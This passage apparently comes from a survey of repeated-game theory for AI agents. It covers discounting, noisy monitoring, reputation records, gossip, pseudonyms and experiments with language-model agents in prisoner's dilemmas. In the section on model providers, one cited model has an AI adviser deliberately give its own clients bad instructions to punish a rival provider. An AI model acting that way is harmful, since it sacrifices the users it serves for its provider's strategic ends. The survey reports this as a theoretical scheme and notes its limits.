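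Firms are also unlikely to know either discount factor exactly, particularly when it depends on the other firm's record-keeping. They can still use Blackwell equilibria, the strategies mentioned earlier, which must hold at every sufficiently high δ, even when the players' discount factors differ. Nash reversion in the two-action game and one day of mutual penalising in the three-action game are both Blackwell equilibria. Firms that know only that δ is above 0.3 could use the one-day penalty but not Nash reversion.

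Randomised punishments usually fail this test because a player randomises willingly only if each action leads to the same total payoff. The difference between two such totals is today's difference, plus δ times tomorrow's, plus δ² times the next day's, and so on. If that sum is zero across a range of values of δ, every term must be zero, so the actions must give the player the same payoff today.

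The randomised punishment for agents that can renegotiate does not meet this condition, because the punisher gets 3 by defecting against a cooperating offender and 0 by penalising it. Ruling out such punishments can weaken deterrence. In one example from *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, an opponent can hold a player's payoff down to 1/2 if it randomises freely, to 3/4 if it has to be indifferent within the round, and to 1 if it cannot randomise.

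The requirement is much more restrictive when agents observe each other poorly. Suppose each agent sees only its own noisy signal of what the other did, and the errors in the two signals are independent. Permanent mutual defection is then the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent cannot tell whether its partner has seen a reason to punish, so cooperation requires agents to be exactly indifferent between rewarding and punishing, and that indifference depends on the exact value of δ.

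### Model providers as the long-lived players

Two clients may meet only once, while the companies whose models advise them interact repeatedly. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats these providers as the players. A large population of clients plays many copies of a game at once, and each client follows the instructions of one provider. A provider's payoff is the total payoff of its clients. Every provider knows what share of the clients in each role the other providers advise, but a client does not know which provider advised its opponent.

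This can matter even in a single round if a provider advises clients on both sides. Suppose one provider advises 90% of clients on each side of the two-action game and another advises the rest. The larger provider does best by telling its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. The smaller one tells its clients to defect, and they get an average payoff of 2.8, compared with 1.8 for the larger provider's clients. Shaki and colleagues prove that, in a prisoner's dilemma, a sufficiently large provider always does worse per client than its smaller rival.

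When the game repeats, providers can punish each other. Their δ depends on how long they expect to stay in business with many clients, so it can be close to 1 even if each round matches entirely new clients. But it is hard to tell which provider to punish, because providers see how often clients in each role choose each action, but not which provider advised them. If 1% too many clients defect, any provider with enough clients in that role could be responsible.

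Shaki and colleagues solve this with random tests, inspecting one provider at a time:

1. Over a long block of rounds, all providers follow the agreed instructions, except that the provider under inspection occasionally gives all its clients in each role the same random instruction. The others cannot predict when.
2. If the overall change in behaviour is ever larger than that provider could cause alone, somebody else must have deviated. Inspection moves to the next provider.
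3. If this does not happen but departures from the agreed behaviour are too frequent, the others hold the inspected provider to its minmax value for exactly K rounds and then resume the inspection.
4. Otherwise, a new block begins with the same provider under inspection.

A provider that often deviates while another is under inspection will eventually deviate during one of the tests, and the combined change will show that a second provider is involved. A provider that deviates during its own inspection either triggers the punishment or deviates so rarely that it gains very little.

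The punishment must last long enough that even a provider that earned its highest possible payoff throughout the block would end up no better off than with its target payoff. If the highest payoff is 3, the target is 2 and the minmax value is 1, the punishment must be about as long as the block. It must also end, because an innocent provider may run too many tests by chance, and if punishments were permanent, a false alarm would eventually end cooperation for good.

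These strategies let sufficiently patient providers get as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above their minmax values. The strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no provider can raise its discounted average payoff by more than a small amount ε by deviating. This is a weak requirement for very patient providers, because at δ = 0.9999 a one-time gain of 100 raises the average by only 0.01. A provider interested in the money might still take it.

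The theorem also does not establish subgame perfection, so the other providers may not want to carry out the punishment after a deviation, because it can hurt their own clients. In one example, three suspects in a heist (a planner, a burglar and a driver) each name another as the culprit. Each provider advises 80% of the suspects in one role and 10% in each of the others. To punish the provider that mainly advises planners, the other two tell their burglars and drivers to name the planner. But together they also advise 20% of planners, and those clients are convicted as well.

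Shaki and colleagues present the model as a possible future, not a description of current deployments. It assumes clients follow their instructions and cannot change provider. A client who learned that its provider was giving it bad advice to punish a competitor would have good reason to leave.

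## Mistakes, hidden defections and changing partners

An honest provider can fail a random inspection by chance, and an honest agent that trades directly with another can similarly appear to defect. A network fault or a misread file may make its delivery worthless, and the receiving agent sees only the result. Most of the thresholds so far also assume that the same two agents keep meeting, but a software agent may deal with a different partner every time.

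### Forgiving mistakes without inviting cheats

Suppose each agent in the two-action game fails on 1% of the days it tries to cooperate. Its partner then gets worthless work, as if the agent had defected. At least one delivery fails on about 2% of days, so grim trigger ends cooperation after about 50 days on average. If the agents instead defect for two days after a failure and then cooperate again, they try to cooperate on about 96% of days.

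The table compares three lengths of punishment at this error rate. The averages run from the first day of the relationship:

| Days of mutual defection after a bad delivery | Lowest δ that deters defection | Average payoff at δ = 0.9 | Average payoff at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.636 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.510 | 1.89 | 1.83 |
| Forever | 0.510 | 1.84 | 1.33 |

Errors slightly raise the minimum discount factors needed to sustain cooperation, which are 0.618 for two days of punishment and 0.5 for grim trigger when there are no errors, because cooperation is worth less when it sometimes fails. With errors, permanent punishment also hurts the most patient agents most, because they give the most weight to the long period after the first failure.

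The agents can also excuse some failures. At δ = 0.9, they could use a public random signal to excuse up to 39% of bad deliveries and start a two-day punishment after the rest, without making defection worthwhile. At that limit, cooperation would last about 82 days at a time instead of 50. If they excused half of bad deliveries, an agent would gain by defecting.

The day of amends described earlier, on which the offender cooperates while its partner defects, lowers the agents' combined payoff by only 1 per failure, compared with 4 for two days of mutual defection. But both agents have to agree on whose delivery failed.

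### Punishing when nobody can be sure

In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose members agree to keep output low but cannot tell whether anyone has overproduced, or who. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces and also when demand is weak. The firms cooperate until the price drops below a trigger level, then compete as in the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of periods before returning to low output.

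With a suitable trigger and a long enough price war, no firm cheats, so every firm knows that a low price came from weak demand. The firms fight the price war anyway, because a firm that expected low prices to go unpunished would overproduce.

Something similar happens if the two service agents see only the quality of a joint forecast. Suppose the forecast is poor on 10% of days when both cooperate and on 60% when one defects, and that the payoffs are averages, so a single day's result does not reveal what the other agent did. At δ = 0.9, the agents need four days of mutual defection after each poor forecast to deter cheating, compared with two if they could observe each other perfectly. They spend about 29% of their time in punishment, although neither ever cheats. Even permanent punishment deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.714.

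The agents lose this much because the signal does not show which of them defected, so they can only punish both. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a folk theorem that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved in 1994 for public signals that make every deviation statistically detectable and distinguish one player's deviations from another's. With such a signal, players can shift future payoffs from the likely deviator to the others, much as the bonus for punishers did, so a false alarm redistributes payoffs without destroying them. Sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation at any payoffs better than those of a one-shot equilibrium, even if the signal is almost uninformative, although a weaker signal requires a higher δ.

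A single signal becomes much less useful as the group grows. Let N be the number of players and K the number of bits in the public signal. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya showed that when each player's action affects the signal only with some noise, incentives to cooperate vanish as (1 − δ)N/K grows. This ratio is 100 for a marketplace of 10,000 agents with δ = 0.99 that publishes one verdict a day, good or bad. Publishing a one-bit rating for each agent would lower it to 0.01. If the group can only reward or punish everybody together, the patience needed for cooperation rises almost exponentially with the group's size.

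Private signals make cooperation harder still to sustain. Suppose each agent logs only the quality of what it receives. If the first agent starts punishing after a bad delivery, the second may see an unprovoked defection and start a punishment of its own. The threat to punish may also lack credibility, because if both agents are supposed to cooperate, the first should conclude that the bad delivery was an accident and may prefer to ignore it.

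Capitaine and colleagues list several ways around this, including letting players communicate, assuming that private signals are almost perfect, and using strategies that work whatever players believe about each other's history. Communication seems the natural choice for software agents, which could exchange a receipt after each delivery, but they would need a reason to write honest receipts. When the punishment is mutual defection, an agent that reports a failure also punishes itself. Under the day of amends, the reporting agent gets 3 instead of 2, so it would profit from inventing complaints.

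### Testing for cheating before punishing

Capitaine and colleagues also propose Test-then-Punish, a method for players who see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them. The players agree on how often each will take each action and keep testing whether the actions played so far fit that agreement. Once the evidence against someone is strong enough, they all switch to a one-shot Nash equilibrium forever.

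The lopsided arrangement, in which the second agent defects on 40% of days, needs something like this if no public signal picks the days. The second agent then has to pick them privately at random, so no single defection proves that it is defecting too often.

The first version of the test keeps a running score for each player, which starts at 1. Every round, the players use a player's earlier actions to estimate how likely its latest action was, divide that estimate by the agreed probability of the action, and multiply the player's score by the result. If the second agent really defects the agreed 40% of the time, its score does not rise on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches a given level. With two players and a trigger level of 40, the chance of a false alarm over the whole infinite game is at most 5%.

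An agent that defects every day from the start reaches a score of 40 after seven days. One that defects on half the days, instead of 40%, takes roughly 300 days. Slower detection requires more patience, because δ^τ replaces δ in the usual threshold, where τ is the longest expected detection time for deviations large enough to matter. For the second agent, δ^τ must be at least 0.36, so δ must be at least about 0.864 if detection takes seven days and about 0.997 if it takes 300.

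Because the running score uses the whole record, it is slow to detect defection that begins after a long period of cooperation. If the second agent kept to the agreement for 1,000 days and then defected every day, the test would take about 100 days to detect the change instead of seven. The theorem therefore covers only deviators who defect at a constant rate, and it guarantees a Nash equilibrium but not subgame perfection.

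The second version divides the game into blocks and tests each block separately, so an agent can't use good behaviour in earlier blocks to offset later defections. It deters every kind of deviation, up to a small approximation error, and the threats are credible after all but a small share of histories. An agent can still defect early in a block and cooperate later, but a patient agent gains little from this reordering.

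In exchange, the block test has no lifetime limit on false alarms. With a tolerated gap of ten percentage points, the paper's bound on the chance of a false alarm is about 15% for a block of 200 rounds and 0.04% for a block of 500. Even at 0.04%, false alarms keep accumulating over an endless game, and each one causes a permanent loss. Longer blocks reduce the risk but give a cheat more time before the next check. Temporary punishments, like those in Shaki and colleagues' scheme for model providers, would avoid permanent losses.

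### A different partner every time

An agent that rotates among 100 partners meets each one once every 100 interactions. If δ is 0.99 per interaction, the next meeting with the same partner has a weight of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, which is too low for Nash reversion to sustain cooperation in the two-action game. With that δ, the agent could rotate among at most 68 partners for Nash reversion to sustain cooperation.

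A shared record restores the weight to 0.99, because the very next partner can punish the defection. This works when the agent deals with its partners one at a time, because it then gains from cheating only one partner but loses with all of them. But a software agent might cheat all 100 partners at once. Wolitzky describes a result by Bernheim and Whinston that pooling punishments does not help when identical games run simultaneously and everyone observes everything, because the gain from cheating grows as fast as the loss.

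Cooperation is possible in theory even without records. In the 1990s, Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison analysed populations of anonymous players who meet at random and know only what has happened to them. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, and then defects against everyone. One defection spreads like an infection until it comes back to the player who started it. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so in a population of 100, defection takes at least seven rounds to reach everyone.

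A player who sees a defection may prefer to keep cooperating for a while, to slow the spread. Ellison made the threat credible by making it less severe, for example by letting a public random signal occasionally restart cooperation. This version also tolerates rare mistakes in a population of fixed size. But if 100 agents each err in 1% of rounds, the chance that a round passes without any error is again only 0.37, so defection would be spreading almost all the time.

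Contagion also fails to sustain cooperation if a few players always defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that if each player in a large anonymous population has a small independent probability of being such a defector, average payoffs stay close to those of mutual defection, however patient the players are. One more defector barely changes what a large population does, so a rational player can imitate one with almost no loss of payoff. Letting players recognise each other helps only if particular pairs meet often enough, which requires (1 − δ)N not to be too large.

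Gossip can supply the missing information. If partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they play, each conversation carries more information as the population grows. Cooperation then requires (1 − δ) log N to be small, which is much easier to achieve. For 10,000 agents with δ = 0.999, (1 − δ)N is 10, while (1 − δ) log N is about 0.009.

Players may also block or falsify messages about defections. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, considers players who observe and message only their neighbours in a network. The folk theorem holds for every such game if the network stays connected after the removal of any one player, and can fail otherwise. One liar cannot block news of a defection in a ring, because the news travels in both directions, but the player at the centre of a star can hide a defection or invent one. A marketplace where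 a single platform agent relays every message is a star, so its members depend on that agent's honesty.

### Records that show why an agent defected

A simple record might count how often an agent has defected. *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) shows that such a record cannot support cooperation in the two-action game if every agent has to strictly prefer the action its strategy prescribes. An agent gains 1 by defecting, whether its partner cooperates or defects. It will therefore cooperate with agents in good standing only if another defection on its record reduces its future payoffs by more than 1, and defect against agents in bad standing only if the same entry reduces them by less than 1. Both conditions cannot hold, because the record does not show whom the agent defected against.

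Counting defections can work in other prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. Clark and colleagues study a tolerant grim trigger, under which an agent keeps its good standing until it has, say, five recorded defections, so a few mistakes don't trigger punishment. But each time an agent punishes another, it adds a defection to its own record, and it may eventually be punished itself. If the gain from cheating a cooperator is at least as large as the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, punishments lead to more punishments until cooperation collapses.

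A second version prevents this escalation by having agents who are close to losing their standing cooperate with everybody, even known defectors. It can sustain nearly full cooperation among long-lived agents that rarely err, provided that being cheated lowers an agent's payoff enough. In the two-action game, a lone cooperator's payoff would have to be below −1 instead of 0.

Improving the record is easier. Wolitzky explains that a folk theorem holds quite generally if records also show what an agent's partners did to it. In the two-action game, a marketplace could mark an agent as bad only if it defected while its partner cooperated. Two agents in good standing cooperate, and both defect if either is in bad standing. Punishing a defector then leaves no mark on the punisher's record, and the arrangement works if δ is at least 1/2 per interaction. An agent in bad standing could still spoil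 its punisher's record by unexpectedly cooperating, though this would lower its own payoff by 1. Recording each partner's standing at the time of the interaction would prevent this.

Another solution is to punish by refusing to trade. Suppose a refusal gives both agents a payoff between 1 and 2. No agent would refuse a partner it expects to cooperate, so refusals are never disguised cheating, and the record does not need to include the reasons for them. Clark and colleagues proved a folk theorem for such games when each agent's record shows only its own actions.

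Someone also has to write the record honestly. Wolitzky cites strong evidence of retaliation on eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to post their ratings shortly after buyers posted theirs, especially when both ratings were negative. A buyer who expected this had a reason not to report being cheated. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers in this way and kept only buyers' ratings of sellers.

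### Gossip among language-model agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested whether language-model agents can use gossip to cooperate with strangers. In their main game, a donor decides whether to give up some of its own payoff so that a recipient gains a larger amount. The two then switch roles and move on to new partners. No pair meets twice, so a recipient cannot reward or punish its donor directly. When gossip is allowed, the recipient sends the whole group a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

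In theory, always refusing to donate is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium without gossip. With it, cooperation becomes an equilibrium if δ is at least the donor's cost divided by the recipient's benefit, although universal defection remains one too. Zhu and colleagues set δ to 0.99 and ran each of eight models five times. The table shows the average share of decisions in which donors cooperated, in the version of the game with no fixed end:

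| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The lower results are uncertain, with standard errors between 0.16 and 0.24. Judging from the reported scores, each agent also made only about four decisions as a donor, so the experiment is better evidence of how cooperation starts than of whether it lasts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

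The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models followed the incentives closely. They mostly refused to donate when the game had a known last round, even with gossip, and they generally cooperated more as δ rose. Some of the other models kept cooperating when, in theory, they had no incentive to. The reasoning models also tended to criticise defectors, while the others mostly described defections in neutral terms.

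Zhu and colleagues then added agents that always defected. When one such agent never gossiped, the others cooperated with it less and less as reports accumulated. In another test, two such agents praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Most models still earned more than those two, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

Replacing the messages with a single bit, 0 or 1, sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents were told which value was good. Even when told, several models did worse than with full gossip. This loosely fits the theory of records, since a sentence, unlike a bit, can explain the circumstances of a defection. But the experiment does not establish that this is the reason, because full messages also differ from a single bit in tone and length.

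### Leaving for a new partner

A defector can also avoid punishment by ending the relationship. If new partners cooperate from the first day and cannot see its history, it can cheat each of them once and leave. In the two-action game it would get a payoff of 3 every day.

*Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* by Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) models this problem. Any player can leave at any time and start again with a stranger, so the only punishment is having to start again. Every new relationship must therefore begin with a period of low payoffs, which the paper calls hazing. In one of its examples, each player gets 8 a round when both cooperate, and a player can get 17 by defecting against a cooperator. New partners get 1 each in the first round and 2 each in the second, and then cooperate fully. A player who repeatedly cheats in the third round and leaves averages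 (1 + 2 + 17)/3, or about 6.7 a round. A sufficiently patient player does better by staying and getting 8 a round.

For the two-action game at δ = 0.9, two days of mutual defection at the start are enough, by the same calculation as for a two-day punishment between fixed partners. Fixed partners that never err never carry out the punishment, but strangers go through the two days in every new relationship, so honest agents average 1.81 instead of 2.

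Sometimes the partners cannot share this initial loss equally. Fleischmann and colleagues give a symmetric game in which the hazing with the smallest loss is a single round where one player gets 5 and the other gets 50. They also prove that minimizing the loss from hazing is NP-hard in general, although there is a reasonably fast method when the partners aim for the highest total payoff and the payoffs are not huge numbers.

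### Erased records and new identities

Records and gossip are less effective at sustaining cooperation if agents can tamper with them. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) proves that players with very long lifespans almost never cooperate if they can erase entries from their records. A player who can delete today's entry can always show tomorrow's partner the same record as today's, so its prospects never get worse. It therefore cooperates only to improve them. Because they can improve only so far, it cooperates in a limited number of rounds, which make up a negligible share of a long life.

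Adding false entries does the same damage if the record is noisy. It does no harm if the genuine entries are perfectly accurate, because partners can refuse to cooperate with anyone whose record contains a defection, and invented good entries can't remove that defection.

Taking a new identity erases the whole record at once. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a large population in which a fixed share α of players leaves each round and newcomers replace them. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the two-action game. Everyone can see the full history of every name. If names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time by punishing only those who deviated in the previous round. If new names are free, a player can defect and return as a newcomer.

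One response is for everybody to defect forever once anyone has defected. This removes the advantage of taking a new name, but at any positive error rate the first mistake ends cooperation for the whole population. A more robust convention requires newcomers to cooperate with established players, while established players sometimes defect against them. A player who cheats and starts again under a new name then loses about as much as it gained by cheating.

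In the two-action game, the average payoff under this convention approaches 2 − α/(2 − α) as the population grows and mistakes become rare. If players last 100 rounds on average, established players defect against newcomers about half the time, and the average payoff is 1.995. If players last only five rounds on average, established players defect against newcomers 69% of the time, and the average payoff is 1.89. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better, so some loss from distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when players can change names freely. The loss is small for long-lived agents and larger for those that firms replace often.

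*The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* reaches a similar conclusion with evolutionary models. Tit for tat is stable against players who keep changing their names only if new identities are expensive enough. Players who rely on reputation can defeat these name-changers only by rarely cooperating with strangers, which makes the whole population worse off.

A marketplace could charge an entry fee instead. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players may exclude poor ones. A fee for AI agents would have the same problem if their owners differ greatly in wealth.

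They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in each marketplace. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs a new pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic blind signature. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the page inside. Other players can verify the signature, but neither they nor the intermediary can link the pseudonym to the person. Anyone may still trade under an ordinary name, but the other players will defect against anyone who does.

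For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue these identifiers to owners rather than to agents, since a firm can start a new agent at almost no cost. It would also need a reliable way to tell which firm is behind an application for an identifier, and firms that can set up subsidiaries cheaply could still obtain several.

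## Experiments with language-model agents in repeated dilemmas

Reliable identities and honest records can make cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection usually remains one too. Experiments with language models show which equilibrium the agents reach. Some also vary δ, which tests the folk theorem's central prediction that cooperation depends on how much future payoffs count.

### Repetition compared with other mechanisms

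The broadest of these experiments, *CoopEval*, covers the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game. Its six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In the repeated games, every possible match-up of the six played three times. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points. Actions had neutral labels such as A0 and A1 to make agents less likely to recite a famous strategy.

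Agents in the repeated games saw the last three rounds, and their prompts gave an 80% chance of another round. To reduce the role of luck, the experimenters always ran 15 rounds and discounted later rounds in the score. Three rounds of history are enough for grim trigger, because once both agents defect, the history they see always contains a defection. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger can sustain cooperation in all four games.

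The benchmark compares repetition with three alternatives. One is reputation, in which agents meet a new partner each round and see that partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done, which helps an agent distinguish a partner that cheated from one that was punishing a cheat.

A mediator is a program that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it. A well-designed mediator cooperates if every agent delegates, and otherwise defects on behalf of those that did. An agent that doesn't delegate therefore cannot exploit those that do. This works much like grim trigger, but within a single round.

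Contracts attach payments to actions. In the two-action game, suppose each cooperator collects 2 from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 2, whereas an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 − 2 = 1. Against a defector, an agent gets 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is therefore the better choice whatever the other agent does. The agents proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

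The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulated selection of better-scoring models:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
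| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these scores equal the weighted share of cooperative choices. In the traveler's dilemma, a score of 0.36 means that the lower of the two prices averaged about $3.08, on a scale from $2 to $5. In the trust game, the players' total payoff is the same whether the second player shares the returns or keeps them, so a score of 0.89 means that first players invested about 89% of the time. It doesn't show how often second players shared, although first players are unlikely to have kept investing if they rarely saw a return.

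Without any mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, with or without reasoning. Most of the remaining cooperation came from GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time outside the public goods game.

Repetition helped in every game, but the results do not follow the theory's patience requirements. Repetition achieved little in the traveler's dilemma, which needs the lowest δ of the four games (0.25), while the trust game had the best score despite needing the highest (0.625). δ was high enough in all four games to give the agents an incentive to cooperate, but many failed to start. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often free-rode or undercut in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. An agent that expects the others to defect has good reason to do this, and its first move then confirms the others' fear of defection.

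Reputation did much worse than repetition. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, so a good record seems to have helped an agent little. But partners without a record exist only in the first round, so a general decline in cooperation over time could produce the same pattern. The fuller record scored lower on average than the more limited one, although in theory it should help. The order reversed in some of the benchmark's additional prisoner's dilemma runs, and the difference may be noise.

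Mediators and contracts produced the most cooperation, but both rely on outside enforcement. The benchmark's software always makes the mediator play as announced and transfers the contract payments. The two service agents have no court or platform to enforce either, so the results for repetition are more relevant to them.

The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, also often declined to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

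The experimenters also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons agents gave for their choices. Under every mechanism, agents mostly cited their own payoff and equilibrium play. In the repeated games, they also often mentioned trust or the effect of their choice on the partner's later behaviour. This is consistent with agents cooperating because it raises their own payoff, although a model's written reasons may not have produced its choice.

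### When better-scoring models spread

The selection step in *CoopEval* simulates users repeatedly switching to the models that score best. All six entries start with equal shares of a simulated population. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation multiplies each entry's share by e raised to 0.1 times its average payoff against the current mix, then rescales the shares to sum to one. If one entry's average payoff stays 0.5 above another's, its share relative to the other grows by about 5% a step, or nearly 150-fold in 100 steps.

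Selection strengthened whatever behaviour the rules rewarded. Under repetition, it raised the population's score from 0.59 to 0.99. Without a mechanism, it lowered the score from 0.07 to 0.02, because GPT-4o lost points when it occasionally cooperated.

The simulation reuses the average payoffs from the earlier match-ups, each based on three runs, rather than running new games, and the models do not learn or change. The 0.99 therefore means that some of these six entries both score well and cooperate with each other. It does not show how they would perform against an agent built to exploit them, and *CoopEval* leaves tests of specially trained agents to future work.

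None of the six entries defected constantly in the repeated games. At δ = 0.8 in the two-action game, an agent that always defects averages 1.4 against grim trigger, less than the 2 that cooperators get from each other, so retaliators can keep it from spreading. But it averages 3 against an agent that never retaliates. When everyone cooperates, agents that never retaliate score as well as those that would, so selection does not favor the retaliators.

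In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments that mixed language models with ten classic strategies, including grim trigger and tit for tat. Most tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies of each strategy, and lasted five phases. After each phase, the better-scoring strategies gained copies, and the new population played new matches.

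When each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, selection favoured defection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which almost always defected, grew from two copies to 16. The other eight places went to a version of tit for tat that defects in the first round. Grim trigger, ordinary tit for tat and GPT-4o mini all disappeared, though all three survived when the chance of ending was 10% or 25%.

### Does cooperation rise with δ?

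These tournaments also test whether models respond to δ. With no other discounting, a 75% chance of ending corresponds to δ = 0.25. With the payoffs used, 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5. A model that follows the incentives should defect at 0.25 and can cooperate at 0.75 or 0.9.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated an earlier experiment with human subjects, using agents based on GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10 give a threshold of about 0.54. The continuation probabilities were 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so they fall on both sides of it. The table shows how often players cooperated in each experiment:

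| Players | Threshold | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six entries in *CoopEval* | 0.50 | Not tested | 86% at 0.7, 77% at 0.8, 84% at 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 2% at 0.25 | 77% at 0.75, 85% at 0.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 96% at 0.25 | 87% at 0.75, 88% at 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.50 | Not tested | 47% at 0.75, 63% at 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.50 | Not tested | 80% at 0.75, 81% at 0.9 |
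| Six models in Zheng and colleagues | 0.54 | 33% at 0, 38% at 0.5 | 38% at 0.75 |
| People in the earlier experiment | 0.54 | 9% at 0, 27% at 0.5 | 38% at 0.75 |

*CoopEval* describes cooperation under repetition as insensitive to δ, but it tested this only in the prisoner's dilemma and only at three values above the threshold where grim trigger can sustain cooperation. The theory gives no reason to expect a jump between those values. The dip at δ = 0.8 is probably noise. The main run used that value and scored lower than all four other settings, including two that kept δ at 0.8 and changed only the number of visible rounds.

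When agents' reputation information was limited to their partner's own record, cooperation fell as δ rose, contrary to expectation, from 54% at δ = 0.7 to 41% at 0.8 and 32% at 0.9. The scoring may explain part of this drop, because the first three rounds make up about two thirds of the score at δ = 0.7 but only about a third at 0.9. If cooperation decays as a game goes on, the score will fall as δ rises, even if the agents ignore δ.

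The tournaments do cross the threshold, and the two main models reacted in opposite ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly stopped cooperating at δ = 0.25, as the theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and GPT-4o mini dropped out after two phases, so its 96% cooperation rate comes from only about 120 decisions, most of them opening moves. Even so, the gap between the two models is too large to be due to chance.

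Gemini 2.5 Flash provoked grim trigger even when δ was high. In the tournament where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, it cooperated in only 70% of its rounds against that strategy and averaged 21.9 points a match. Constant cooperation would have earned about 29 in a match of average length, although luck in match lengths could explain some of the difference. Once the model had defected, its best reply was to keep defecting, so its mistake was the first defection. It could not see its opponent's code, so the threat of punishment could not deter it.

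Zheng and colleagues provide the closest comparison between models and people. When the continuation probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, crossing the threshold above which cooperation can be an equilibrium, people cooperated more, but the models' average cooperation rate barely changed. Cooperation fell by varying amounts in five of the six models and rose by less than a percentage point in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, cooperated only 4% and 1% of the time at 0.75. The models played against each other, so some may have stopped cooperating because they kept meeting defectors.

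The same experiment included games with a fixed number of rounds, one of which lasted a single round. That game is equivalent to one with a continuation probability of zero, but the models cooperated 33% of the time with a prompt describing a random ending and 16% with one specifying a single round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 100% of the time with the first prompt and 38% with the second. Each figure is based on about 32 decisions per model, but the size of the difference suggests that mentioning possible further rounds encouraged cooperation, even when their probability was zero.

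Theory predicts defection throughout the longer games with a fixed number of rounds. But the models' average cooperation rate rose from 16% in one-round games to 24% in four-round games, and people's rose from 10% to 21%. Only o1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the prediction, cooperating at most about 3% of the time.

### Reaching an equilibrium by reasoning

Agents may also reach an equilibrium by working out each other's strategies as they play. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives conditions under which this is certain to happen eventually. Each agent starts with a finite list of strategies that its opponent might be using and a probability for each. As the game goes on, it repeats three steps:

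1. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the opponent's actions so far.
2. It draws one strategy from the list at random, according to those probabilities.
3. It plans a best reply to that strategy for the rest of the game.

Earlier theorems of this kind assumed that agents always choose the best reply to everything they believe. Kang instead has agents act on a single random draw, because language models generate their answers by sampling. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the expected loss from acting on one draw is at most the chance that two independent draws differ. If an agent gives one strategy a probability of 90% and another 10%, that chance is 18%. At 99% and 1%, it is about 2%.

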